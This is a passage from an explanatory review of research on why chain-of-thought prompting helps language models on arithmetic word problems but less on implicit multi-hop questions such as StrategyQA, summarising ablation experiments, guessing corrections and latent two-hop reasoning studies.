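These theorems establish which tasks a transformer could perform with some setting of its weights, but not whether training would find that setting. Feng and colleagues tested this by training transformers on their two arithmetic tasks and two standard programming problems. Models trained to answer directly failed on all four, with accuracy mostly below 60 percent. Models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and could also handle inputs longer than those in training.

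The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't predict how many steps of a word problem a given model can do without writing them out. When Sprague and colleagues asked for direct answers on GSM8K, GPT-4o still solved 58.8 percent of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.2 percent. Strong models can evidently do a lot of multi-step arithmetic in the few passes that a short answer takes.

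Chain of thought sometimes helps even when depth is unlikely to be the problem. In the basic version of the coin-flip test by Wei and colleagues, only two people may flip the coin. LaMDA 137B scored 49.0 percent when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 99.6 percent with chain of thought. A network that size should have enough layers to track two possible flips, and PaLM 540B solved the test without written steps. More likely, LaMDA had not learned to do the task in one pass but could write out and follow the steps in its exemplars.

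### Three changes to the prompt

Written steps might help for reasons other than letting the model use earlier results in later steps. Wei and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing what the exemplars prompted the model to write. The table gives LaMDA 137B's percentage accuracy on GSM8K and three easier sets of word problems, averaged over five orderings of the exemplars.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
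|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

Writing only an equation recovered 78 percent of the gain from chain of thought on SVAMP and 89 percent on ASDiv, where many problems take only one or two steps and the equation is easy to read off the question. On GSM8K it gave no gain, so the benefit of chain of thought doesn't come just from putting the problem into mathematical form. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are too hard for the model to translate into an equation without first reasoning through them in words.

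In the paper's example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 percent more in the next 20 minutes. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". The equation mistranslates the problem, because the 20 is a number of minutes. But it happens to equal 9, the correct answer, so LaMDA's final mistake was in the calculation. With chain of thought, LaMDA first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period, then added 4 and 5. The equation-only prompt requires a harder translation and also makes the model evaluate the whole expression at once, so the low GSM8K score may reflect both difficulties.

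The row of dots tests whether extra computation alone explains the improvement. The exemplars had one dot for each character in the equation, which gave the model extra forward passes without letting it write anything useful. Accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering. This fits the depth explanation, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. The test is imperfect, because a full chain of thought is longer than an equation, so the dots provided less extra computation, and LaMDA had no training in using them. Some recent models do gain from filler tokens.

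In the remaining variation, the exemplars gave the answer before the reasoning. That reasoning could still help the model retrieve relevant knowledge, but the model had to answer before writing any reasoning of its own. Accuracy again stayed close to that of direct answering, so seeing worked solutions in the prompt isn't enough. This test can't rule out that the model recalls something useful while writing its own steps.

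LaMDA improved by only 7.8 points on GSM8K, so there is little gain to explain here. Wei and colleagues also tested the three variations with PaLM 540B on GSM8K and drew the same conclusions. On coin flips, where LaMDA had gained about 50 points, its accuracy was 50.7 percent with dots and 50.2 percent with reasoning given after the answer.

### Planning the calculation and carrying it out

A chain of thought on a word problem contains both a plan (which operations to do, on which quantities) and the results of carrying it out. Sprague and colleagues separated the two by having models write the plan as a Python program. For the elves problem, it might be:

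```
left = 60 - 60 / 3
left = left - 10
teams = left / 5
```

The program specifies every operation but contains no intermediate results. The researchers compared five settings, all with exemplars in the prompt:

- the model answers directly;
- the model writes a plan and then immediately gives the answer;
- the model writes a plan and then works through it step by step;
- the model uses ordinary chain of thought;
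- the model writes a plan and a Python interpreter runs it.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on GSM8K, followed by accuracy on GSM8K-Hard, the version with larger numbers.

| Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5 / 2.9 | 20.1 / 4.4 | 39.1 / 12.8 | 32.8 / 12.3 |
| Plan, then answer | 10.6 / 3.0 | 19.6 / 5.5 | 42.2 / 15.8 | 39.3 / 17.4 |
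| Plan, then steps | 45.0 / 18.7 | 78.7 / 32.4 | 94.7 / 49.7 | 92.0 / 51.5 |
| Chain of thought | 56.2 / 20.3 | 86.4 / 32.4 | 96.1 / 47.8 | 94.2 / 52.2 |
| Plan, then Python | 59.8 / 44.2 | 80.3 / 57.9 | 94.4 / 68.0 | 90.5 / 70.4 |

On GSM8K, chain of thought raised the four models' average by 57.1 points, from 26.1 to 83.2 percent. A plan without worked results raised it by only 1.8 points, to 27.9 percent. The plans must have been mostly sound, because the average was 81.3 percent when Python ran the programs, although the Python setting used different exemplars and so the programs were not identical. The models could usually write a correct program but not get the answer from it without writing down intermediate results.

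This is stronger evidence than the row of dots, because writing a program also gives the model dozens of extra forward passes and, unlike the dots, the program is relevant to the problem. When the model answers straight from the plan, it still lacks the intermediate results, and accuracy rises steeply once it writes them.

Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to tools that execute a plan exactly. The advantage of one such tool, Python, depended on the size of the numbers. It beat chain of thought only for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, but for all four models on GSM8K-Hard, by 18 to 26 points. Larger numbers make each operation harder for a language model, while Python computes it exactly. Python's average still fell from 81.3 percent on GSM8K to 60.1 percent on GSM8K-Hard. Calculation errors can't explain that drop, so GSM8K-Hard must also be harder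 in some other way.

The researchers also used three tests of formal logic, in which the models wrote logical formulas and a theorem prover called Z3 solved them. Across the arithmetic and logic tests, using a tool beat chain of thought in 12 of 20 comparisons. It did better in seven of the eight comparisons on ContextHub, which has two of the logic tests, and worse in all four on FOLIO, the third. On FOLIO, between 17 and 47 percent of the models' formulas would not run, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random guesses. A solver helps only if the model can write a plan in the solver's language, whereas a chain of thought can use ordinary words.

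Wei and colleagues had already tried giving their models a calculator, using Python to redo the calculations in an otherwise unchanged chain of thought and carry corrected results into later equations. GSM8K accuracy rose only from 46.9 to 49.6 percent for GPT-3 and from 56.9 to 58.6 percent for PaLM 540B. So with GSM8K's small numbers, the models mostly got individual calculations right once they wrote out the steps, and most of the remaining errors had other causes. In a problem about Stephen's groceries, for example, PaLM 62B gave the total as $53 because it left out the tip.

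### Short steps are also easier to learn

A model may fail to answer in one pass because it never learned to do so in training, even if the calculation would fit in one pass. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, explain this by comparing how much there is to learn for direct answers and for single steps. They imagine a learner that stores answers in a table. If a type of problem has N quantities and each can take K values, a table of direct answers has K^N entries. A table for one step needs only K^a entries, where a is the number of quantities the step uses.

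The elves problem has four given quantities: the number of elves, the fraction that quits, the number that quits later and the team size. If each could take 100 values, a table of direct answers would have 100⁴, or 100 million, entries. Each step uses two quantities, so separate tables for the four steps would have 4 × 100² = 40,000 entries in total. The learner could halve that by using one table for both divisions and another for both subtractions. It could also reuse these tables in other problems. It must also learn which step to take next, but this is usually simple on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues examined 50 problems and found that 49 could be solved by repeatedly choosing an equation with only one unknown.

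A real network doesn't have to store tables, and could do much better if it found a general method. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, or training it further on chosen examples. The model did substantially better on GSM8K after 1,000 examples with written steps than after 7,000 with only answers. They acknowledge that a worked example contains much more information than a bare answer. Even so, the model had not learned to break problems into steps internally from thousands of questions and answers.

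Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, turned the idea into a measurement. They fine-tuned two small models from Google, Gemma-3 1B and 4B, on GSM8K training problems with 14 different styles of solution. For each style, they repeated the training with different numbers of adjustable parameters. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number that lets the model reach a set accuracy on the training problems:

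d_int = min { d : A(d) ≥ τ }

Here d is the number of adjustable parameters, A(d) is the training accuracy with that many, and τ is the accuracy required, which was the same for every style. A low intrinsic dimension means that a small change to the model is enough to learn the task in that form. These are results for the 4B model:

| Style of solution in training | GSM8K test accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Intrinsic dimension (millions) |
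|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 14.9 | 9 | 5,246 |
| Filler text, then answer | 16.5 | 23 | 2,730 |
| Very short chain of thought | 44.6 | 43 | 533 |
| Short chain of thought | 59.0 | 94 | 3.9 |
| Short chain with 8 irrelevant steps | 23.0 | 879 | 1,969 |
| Unrestricted chain of thought | 67.5 | 222 | 2.1 |

(The largest figure exceeds the model's 4 billion parameters because the training method represents each change to the weights as a product of two matrices, which together can contain more numbers than the original.)

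Filler text improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, while a chain of thought restricted to one or two sentences improved it by 44. Adding eight steps from unrelated problems to the short chain made it about nine times as long and removed most of the benefit. Across all 14 styles, intrinsic dimension predicted the accuracy ranking much better than length did, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.31 on a combined score from GSM8K and harder variants.

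All of these figures come from fine-tuned models, so they measure how easily a model learns from each style, and the 44-point difference is not a gain from CoT prompting. Like the prompting experiments, they show that the content of the steps matters far more than their number. The study also included program-style solutions. On ordinary GSM8K problems, running the program gave 62.8 percent accuracy and having the model simulate it gave 64.8 percent. On the harder variants, which include larger numbers, running it gave 43.4 percent and simulating it gave 35.1 percent.

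Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that explaining the benefit mainly by depth "neglects the uncertainty involved in task selection". In their theory, a prompt leaves some doubt about which task the user intends, and exemplars reduce that doubt. Exemplars with written steps also show the model how to divide the problem into smaller tasks that it mastered in training. They argue that chain of thought mainly serves to make the path to the answer unambiguous.

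The experiment with Python plans counts against that as the main reason for the gains on arithmetic. A complete program leaves little doubt about the path, yet writing one added less than 2 points on GSM8K when the model then had to answer immediately. The other part of the theory, about smaller tasks, is compatible with the depth explanation. A model has practised single subtractions many times in training, and each one also fits easily into one forward pass.

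## Why does it help less when the steps must first be worked out?

The small gain on StrategyQA has four plausible explanations. The steps may be so easy that writing them adds little, the model may choose the wrong steps, it may not know the facts, or the yes/no format may hide part of the improvement. All four have some support, and their importance depends on the model. The strongest models of 2024 could answer most of the questions without written steps, so they had little room to improve. Weaker models had plenty of room to improve, but their chains of thought often contained faulty logic or wrong facts. The yes/no format may hide about half of the gain, but even doubled, the gain would be far smaller than on arithmetic.

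### Steps that take little work

Sprague and colleagues attribute the small gain to how easy the steps are. They write that StrategyQA questions may have several steps, but "executing those steps is not complex". Their experiment with Python plans is consistent with this, since nearly all the gain on GSM8K came from working out intermediate results. Chain-of-thought prompting should therefore help little on questions with few intermediate results to work out.

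About two of the three steps in a typical StrategyQA question retrieve facts. To decide whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model needs two dates and a comparison. Neither date depends on the other, so a network could retrieve both at once and then compare them, which takes only two operations in sequence. The dates can also be very rough, because any date in antiquity comes before any date in the computer age, whereas one slightly wrong number usually makes the answer to an arithmetic problem wrong. In some questions, such as the one about melting a Toyota Prius battery, each step uses the answer to the previous one.

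If the steps are easy, a model that knows the facts should do well without writing anything. GPT-4o's direct score of 85.5 percent fits this. Geva and colleagues answered 100 of the questions themselves, with access to Wikipedia, and got 87 percent right. In another sample of 100, experts agreed with the official answer to 94 questions, disagreed on 2 and found no definite answer to the other 4. GPT-4o therefore had little room to improve. (Memorised answers may have raised its direct score, because StrategyQA had been public since 2021.)

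This explanation fits weaker models less well. Without written steps, Mistral 7B answered only 55.8 percent of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing. It should have done much better if it could recall the facts and do the steps easily. The gain can also be large when the steps are easy, as it was for PaLM, which gained 15 points on Sports Understanding.

### Choosing the wrong steps

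A chain of thought can be well written and still follow a bad plan. Geva and colleagues trained a model called BART to split StrategyQA questions into steps. When the question was whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, its plan was, in effect:

1. Find the greatest depth of the Hooke Sea.
2. Find how deep a lifeboat can dive.
3. Check whether the lifeboat can dive deep enough.

The steps fit together, but they don't suit the question because lifeboats don't dive. BART often misapplied sensible types of plan in this way.

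To measure how much the right steps and facts would help, the researchers gave them to another model, RoBERTa. It reads a text and outputs yes or no without writing any steps, so the experiment measures the value of plans and facts, not of chain of thought. They trained it on other question-answering tests and then on StrategyQA. The "correct" steps and paragraphs are those that crowd workers supplied for each question. The accuracies below are averages over seven runs.

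| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 63.6 |
| Question, with paragraphs from a Wikipedia search for the question | 63.6 |
| Question, with paragraphs from a search for BART's steps | 61.7 |
| Question, with paragraphs from a search for the correct steps | 62.0 |
| Question, with the correct paragraphs | 70.7 |
| Correct paragraphs and last step, with the earlier answers left blank | 65.2 |
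| Correct paragraphs and last step, with the earlier answers filled in | 72.0 |

The correct paragraphs added 7.1 points, and the correct steps added another 1.3, which is not much more than the variation between runs. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that facts matter far more than plans, because the paragraphs also give away much of the plan. Workers chose each paragraph because it answers one of the steps. A model that receives a paragraph on Aristotle's life and another on the history of the laptop has a strong hint to compare dates. The 7.1 points therefore combine the value of the facts and the hint, and no condition gave the model the steps without any paragraphs.

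The last two rows are more relevant to written steps. In one, the earlier answers are left blank, so the model sees a final step such as "Is #2 before #1?" and has to work out from the paragraphs what the blanks stand for. In the other, the researchers filled the blanks with a second model's answers to the earlier steps. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher with the blanks filled, so intermediate results can help on implicit multi-hop questions as well as on arithmetic. Some of the difference may arise because the final step with blanks contains less information than the original question. RoBERTa did better with the original question and the paragraphs than with the blanks.

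Katz and colleagues tested planning separately from answering in a larger model, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. They asked it only to list what it would need to look up. For the question "Did the 40th president of the United States forward lolcats to his friends?", the list should contain the year the president died and the year lolcats first appeared. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 found 53 percent of the items on the annotators' lists for StrategyQA. It found 32 percent when the prompt contained only the key terms, such as "lolcats", so it was using more than the topic of the question.

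The researchers also gave the model the correct lists, and its accuracy on the questions did not improve. They concluded that planning alone does not explain the difficulty, because a model must also retrieve the facts and reason with them. The 53 percent figure is rough, since an automatic comparison of phrases could count a different but workable plan as a miss. The lists are also incomplete plans, because they show which facts to look up but not what to do with them. Still, if the main obstacle had been deciding what to look up, the correct lists should have helped. The results on MuSiQue and the Chinese benchmark are consistent with this, because chain of thought added little there even though the questions state the plan.

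### Missing and misremembered facts

Writing steps may help a model recall something it learned in training, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. A misremembered fact can also lead to a wrong answer even when the logic is valid. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) gives the example of a chain about whether California or Texas has more people. The chain puts Texas at 39.53 million and California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. This follows from the two numbers, but the Texas figure is wrong by about ten million. A model that answered directly might have avoided the mistake by relying on a general association between California and a large population, without producing any figures.

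Once a mistake is in the text, later steps can build on it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper about a tool for finding errors in chains of thought, describes a case in which a user traced a wrong answer back to its source. The model first made a tentative statement, then restated it as fact without new evidence. Elsewhere in the same output, the model collected the facts it needed but never compared them. This single case illustrates two ways a chain can fail, but not how common they are.

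For *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama 2 7B write chains of thought for StrategyQA questions, with six worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 then judged whether the reasoning in each chain was valid, using the supporting facts that come with the dataset. The final answer was right in 59 percent of the chains, but only 19 percent of the chains with right answers had valid reasoning. GPT-4's judgments are imperfect. On 100 chains that the researchers also judged, its agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

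Multiplying the two percentages shows how little of the score came from sound reasoning. Out of every 100 chains:

- about 11 had valid reasoning and the right answer (0.59 × 0.19 ≈ 0.11);
- about 48 had invalid reasoning and the right answer;
- 41 had the wrong answer.

If the 41 chains with wrong answers were all invalid too, then 48 of 89 invalid chains (54 percent) reached the right answer. A program that always answers "no" would be right about as often, so the answers from invalid chains were hardly better than guesses.

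A valid chain had to have both its facts and its logic right, so these figures don't separate wrong facts from faulty logic.

An analysis of errors by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, suggests that it had trouble with the logic. *SR-FoT* (2025) introduced a method that prompts the model to state a general rule, then a fact about the case in question, and then a conclusion from the two. The researchers examined 50 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on StrategyQA and found that most of the errors were in the final inference or the general rule. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, most were in the fact about the case. These proportions may differ with ordinary chain of thought, but they suggest that the final step was not trivial for GPT-3.5, though it may be for later models.

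If missing facts limit the gain, letting a model look them up should help. *Take a Step Back* (2023) tested a method in which the model first asks a broader question and uses it to search for relevant text. On StrategyQA, the method changed 15.4 percent of the predictions of Google's PaLM-2L from wrong to right and 6.1 percent from right to wrong. Compared with searching without the broader question, it corrected 12.7 percent of predictions and made 4.4 percent wrong. The retrieved facts evidently helped, but much of the benefit depended on searching for the right ones.

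Geva and colleagues found a similar connection between planning and retrieval. An automated search using the question found 17 percent of the correct paragraphs in its top ten results, while one using the correct steps found 28 percent. People also found more of the paragraphs when they had the steps, 59 percent compared with 51. A bad plan can therefore look like missing knowledge, because the model never searches for the fact it needs. Both automated searches missed most of the correct paragraphs, which helps explain why neither improved RoBERTa's accuracy.

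### What a yes/no score hides

On a yes/no test, some right answers are lucky guesses. A standard correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share c of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Its accuracy a is then

a = c + (1 − c) × g

Solving for c gives

c = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, the correction doubles every gain, because it divides the difference between the two scores by 1 − g. On StrategyQA, Mistral 7B's scores change from 55.8 and 66.1 percent to 11.6 and 32.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B's change from 83.8 and 85.3 percent to 67.6 and 70.6 percent.

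Correcting for guessing raises the average gain from 4.3 to 8.7 points across the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested. The average gain of 52 points on GSM8K hardly changes, because lucky guesses are rare there. The difference between the two tests therefore shrinks from about 48 points to about 43, so guessing accounts for only a small part of it.

The value g = 0.5 assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common, or that the model picks between them at random when it doesn't know. On StrategyQA, where "no" is slightly more common, g would be about 0.54 for a model that always says "no" when unsure and 0.46 for one that always says "yes". For Mistral 7B, this makes a large difference to the corrected scores but a small one to the gain:

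| How the model guesses | g | Direct, corrected (%) | Chain of thought, corrected (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.54 | 3.9 | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| At random | 0.50 | 11.6 | 32.2 | 20.6 |
| Always "yes" | 0.46 | 18.1 | 37.2 | 19.1 |

The corrected gain is much less certain if writing out steps changes how the model guesses. If Mistral 7B guessed "yes" when answering directly and "no" after a chain of thought, the gain would be 8 points, and with the opposite pattern it would be 33.

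The formula also assumes every answer is either known or guessed, which leaves out misremembered facts. The chain about Texas leads to a definite wrong answer, and a model that makes many such mistakes could know more than its corrected score suggests. The formula's c also does not measure sound reasoning. In the experiment by Kawabata and Sugawara, the corrected score for Llama 2 7B's chains is 18 percent, but only about 11 percent of the chains combined valid reasoning with the right answer.

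Other tests confirm that the answer format is not the main obstacle. The coin-flip test also has two possible answers, yet LaMDA gained about 50 points on it. Removing the yes/no format doesn't guarantee a gain, either. BiGGen Bench uses free-form responses, which another model grades from 1 to 5. Sprague and colleagues had their models either respond at once or plan first. Planning raised the average share of responses that scored at least 4 from 71.5 to 72.3 percent. Results for individual models ranged from a 12-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a 24-point loss for Qwen 2 7B. BiGGen Bench is a weaker test than StrategyQA, because a free-form response can contain reasoning even without a plan.

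### A score below chance

Llama 2 7B's direct score on StrategyQA was 31.2 percent, which the guessing correction turns into −37.6 percent. The share of known answers can't be negative, so something other than knowledge and random guessing must have affected the score. Bad luck is unlikely to explain it, because random guessing would almost never score that low, even on a test of only 200 questions. Always giving the same answer doesn't explain it either, because that would score at least 46 percent.

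The extraction program found an answer in every one of Llama 2 7B's direct outputs, and at about the same place in the text as for most other models, so missing answers don't explain the low score. If all of these answers were valid, reversing them would give a score of 68.8 percent, higher than Mistral 7B or Claude 3 Haiku scored when answering directly. Llama 2 7B is unlikely to have known so many of the answers and kept giving the opposite ones. The program may instead have extracted text that was not a proper yes or no, or matched the answers to the wrong labels.

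Geva and colleagues filtered out easy questions, which could also have contributed, because the remaining questions may contain misleading cues. A model that relied on those cues could score below 50 percent. But Mistral 7B, which is about the same size, scored at least 50 percent, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Adding six worked examples to the prompt did not fix the problem. With them, Sprague and colleagues report 30.9 percent for direct answers and 57.9 percent for chain of thought. The chain-of-thought score is close to the 59 percent that Kawabata and Sugawara found for the same model, so the direct score seems to be the faulty one. The apparent 27-point gain is therefore not good evidence that writing steps improved the model's reasoning. Leaving Llama 2 7B out of the zero-shot results lowers the average gain on StrategyQA only from 4.3 to 4.0 points.

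### When written reasoning misleads

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested GPT-3 and other early models on questions about short texts. Adding explanations to the prompt improved most models' accuracy only slightly or moderately, though text-davinci-002 benefited more. The models' own explanations sometimes misstated the text or did not support the answers that followed. Answers with sound explanations were more often correct, so an explanation could still help a reader decide whether to trust an answer.

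Chain of thought can also make accuracy worse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets in which the model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. In one problem, the examples include these:

- [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] → [41, 0, 89]
- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] → [22]

In one experiment, models had to infer a rule from examples, such as keeping everything after the first zero. Two prompts contained the same examples, without written reasoning, but one asked for the answer immediately and the other asked for reasoning first. Direct answering scored 5.1 points higher on average, at about 30 percent compared with 25. The difference was larger on symbolic puzzles than on text, and on two datasets it grew as the researchers added more examples.

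One possible cause is that the reasoning puts a long stretch of text between the examples and the answer. To test this, the researchers had models write irrelevant text before answering, either Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from a number such as 200. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. The researchers also moved the models' own reasoning in front of the examples, so that it no longer separated the examples from the answer. Accuracy rose well above that of ordinary chain of thought but stayed below that of direct answering.

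Distance can't be the only cause, though, because on two of the datasets the models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. The content of the reasoning must therefore have hurt their performance.

In a further experiment on two datasets, Zheng and colleagues asked six models either to state the rule or to apply the correct rule given in the prompt. The models were worse at stating rules than at applying them, which showed that the problem was finding the rule. On GSM8K, by contrast, planning was the easier part.

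The models also gave right answers after stating wrong rules. On MiniSCAN, where made-up words stand for other words or for operations such as repetition, the models' accuracy with chain of thought was 16.7 percent, but they both found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3 percent of cases. In a problem with the rule about the first zero, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a complicated, incorrect rule about comparing neighbouring numbers. Its program for that rule would have output [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model's final answer, [53, 40, 93], was correct.

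Zheng and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning continues alongside written reasoning and often leads to the right answer when the written reasoning is wrong. To estimate how often, they looked at problems that models solved with chain of thought. Cases where the written rule was wrong but direct answering also succeeded were 7.5 times as common on one dataset, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN, as cases where the written rule was right but direct answering failed. This evidence is indirect, since success in a separate direct answer doesn't prove that the same process produced the answer after the chain of thought.

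How deliberation affects people on a task partly predicts whether written reasoning will harm a model. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. In three of them (learning a hidden grammar from examples, recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions), reasoning before answering also lowered models' accuracy substantially. The largest drop they highlight, 36.3 points, is between two different models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview, so it does not show how much chain of thought changes a single model's accuracy. On the other three tasks, chain of thought did not hurt the models and sometimes helped.

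Inferring a pattern resembles answering an implicit multi-hop question because the model must first work out something the prompt doesn't state, and a mistake there can make the rest of the chain wrong. But a pattern problem contains all the necessary evidence in its examples, while a StrategyQA question usually requires facts from memory. The distance effect also matters less for StrategyQA, where the model doesn't have to infer a new rule from the examples in the prompt. Chain of thought lowered average accuracy on the pattern datasets but raised it by a few points on StrategyQA. The pattern experiments make it more plausible that written reasoning helps less when the model has to work out the plan itself, but they don't show that writing steps is harmful on multi-hop questions.

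## How far can models get without writing anything down?

Some questions state how two facts connect, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" On these, chain of thought can help as much as it does on arithmetic, or more. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4o knew both facts, it combined them in 92.8 percent of cases if it wrote out the steps, but in only 7.6 percent if it answered directly. The question's wording shows which steps to take, so the difficulty in answering directly is latent reasoning, which here means identifying John Lennon without writing his name and then using that to recall Yoko Ono. Models released since late 2025 do this much better than GPT-4o.

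### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

A model can fail a two-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts. To rule that out, researchers also ask about each fact separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets both separate questions right and the combined question wrong. The term comes from Press and colleagues, who found this failure throughout the GPT-3 family in 2022 on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The 2025 paper found it again in newer models, on tasks such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18 percent in mixed-language tests among models that could answer both parts.

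Press and colleagues also wrote Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that combine facts. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) used Bamboogle and GSM8K to test which features of the worked examples matter. One model it tested was text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that scored about the same on StrategyQA with and without chain of thought. On Bamboogle, chain of thought raised the model's score by 25 points.

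The researchers then corrupted the reasoning in the exemplars in several ways. In one exemplar, the question is who Dambar Shah's grandchild was. The correct reasoning goes from Dambar Shah to his son, Krishna Shah, and then to Krishna's child, Rudra Shah. The invalid version goes from Dambar Shah to his kingdom, and then to a child of its founder. The Bamboogle scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

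| Working in the exemplars | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Parts in scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that exemplars with invalid reasoning preserve 80 to 90 percent of the performance achieved with valid ones. They preserve less of the gain over direct answering, about three quarters on both tests. When the model reached the right answer after reading invalid exemplars, its own steps were almost always valid. It evidently already knew how to link facts, and needed the exemplars mainly as a cue to write relevant steps in a sensible order.

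The researchers picked both tests because earlier work had found large gains on them, so a 25-point gain may not be typical of multi-hop questions. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so differences of a few points on it could also be due to chance.

### Teaching a model two new facts

With real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model combined them or had already seen the combination in its training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Each of their 693 sets names a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing, and the test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

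To teach the skill, the researchers used 450 of the sets to train the models on both separate facts and on the combined question, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and saved the combined questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of every question, the training data came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

They fine-tuned four models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts and did well on the new combined questions when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they didn't. The two open models, Llama and Qwen, showed no partial progress either, since throughout training they assigned the right answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random between questions.

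When the two facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B did answer some of the combined questions without written steps. It also answered some without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", without using "Hay". That would make the same-document result less impressive. When the facts are in the prompt, the model does have to connect them, but it doesn't have to retrieve either from memory.

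Their strongest evidence for latent reasoning comes from linking invented people to real things. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about the language's creator without naming Scala. No earlier text could have connected this person with the creator, so the model could not have used a shortcut. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered about 20 percent of the combined questions directly, which suggests it succeeded roughly three times in ten when it could recall both facts. The researchers could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

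### Answers that skip the middle step

A model asked "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer correctly because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

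Yang and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such shortcuts. They removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of the roughly 4.8 billion documents they searched. They also left out questions that a model still got right with the person's name deleted. They then took the combined questions for which a model knows both facts and measured the share it answers correctly without written steps, which they call latent composability.

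Without these precautions, latent composability was about three times as high on a similar set of questions. The researchers also checked the celebrity questions by Press and colleagues against a public training corpus. The person and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85 percent of the questions, and for 100 percent of questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

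The strongest models' results depended on the bridge entity, the unstated item in the middle. The table gives latent composability in percent.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All questions | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The overall scores are close to the scores for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES have a year as the intermediate answer, and only 166 have a country. Much of this imbalance comes from the shortcut filter, which removed most questions of the other types. GPT-4o's 7.6 percent is therefore a poor measure of its latent reasoning in general, though it fairly reflects how well the model combined facts when the intermediate answer was a year.

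Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because facts about countries often appear together in the training data. Model size made less difference than the type of bridge entity. On the same questions, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. When models wrote out their steps, larger models improved much more, and the type of bridge entity mattered much less.

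### Why the second lookup fails

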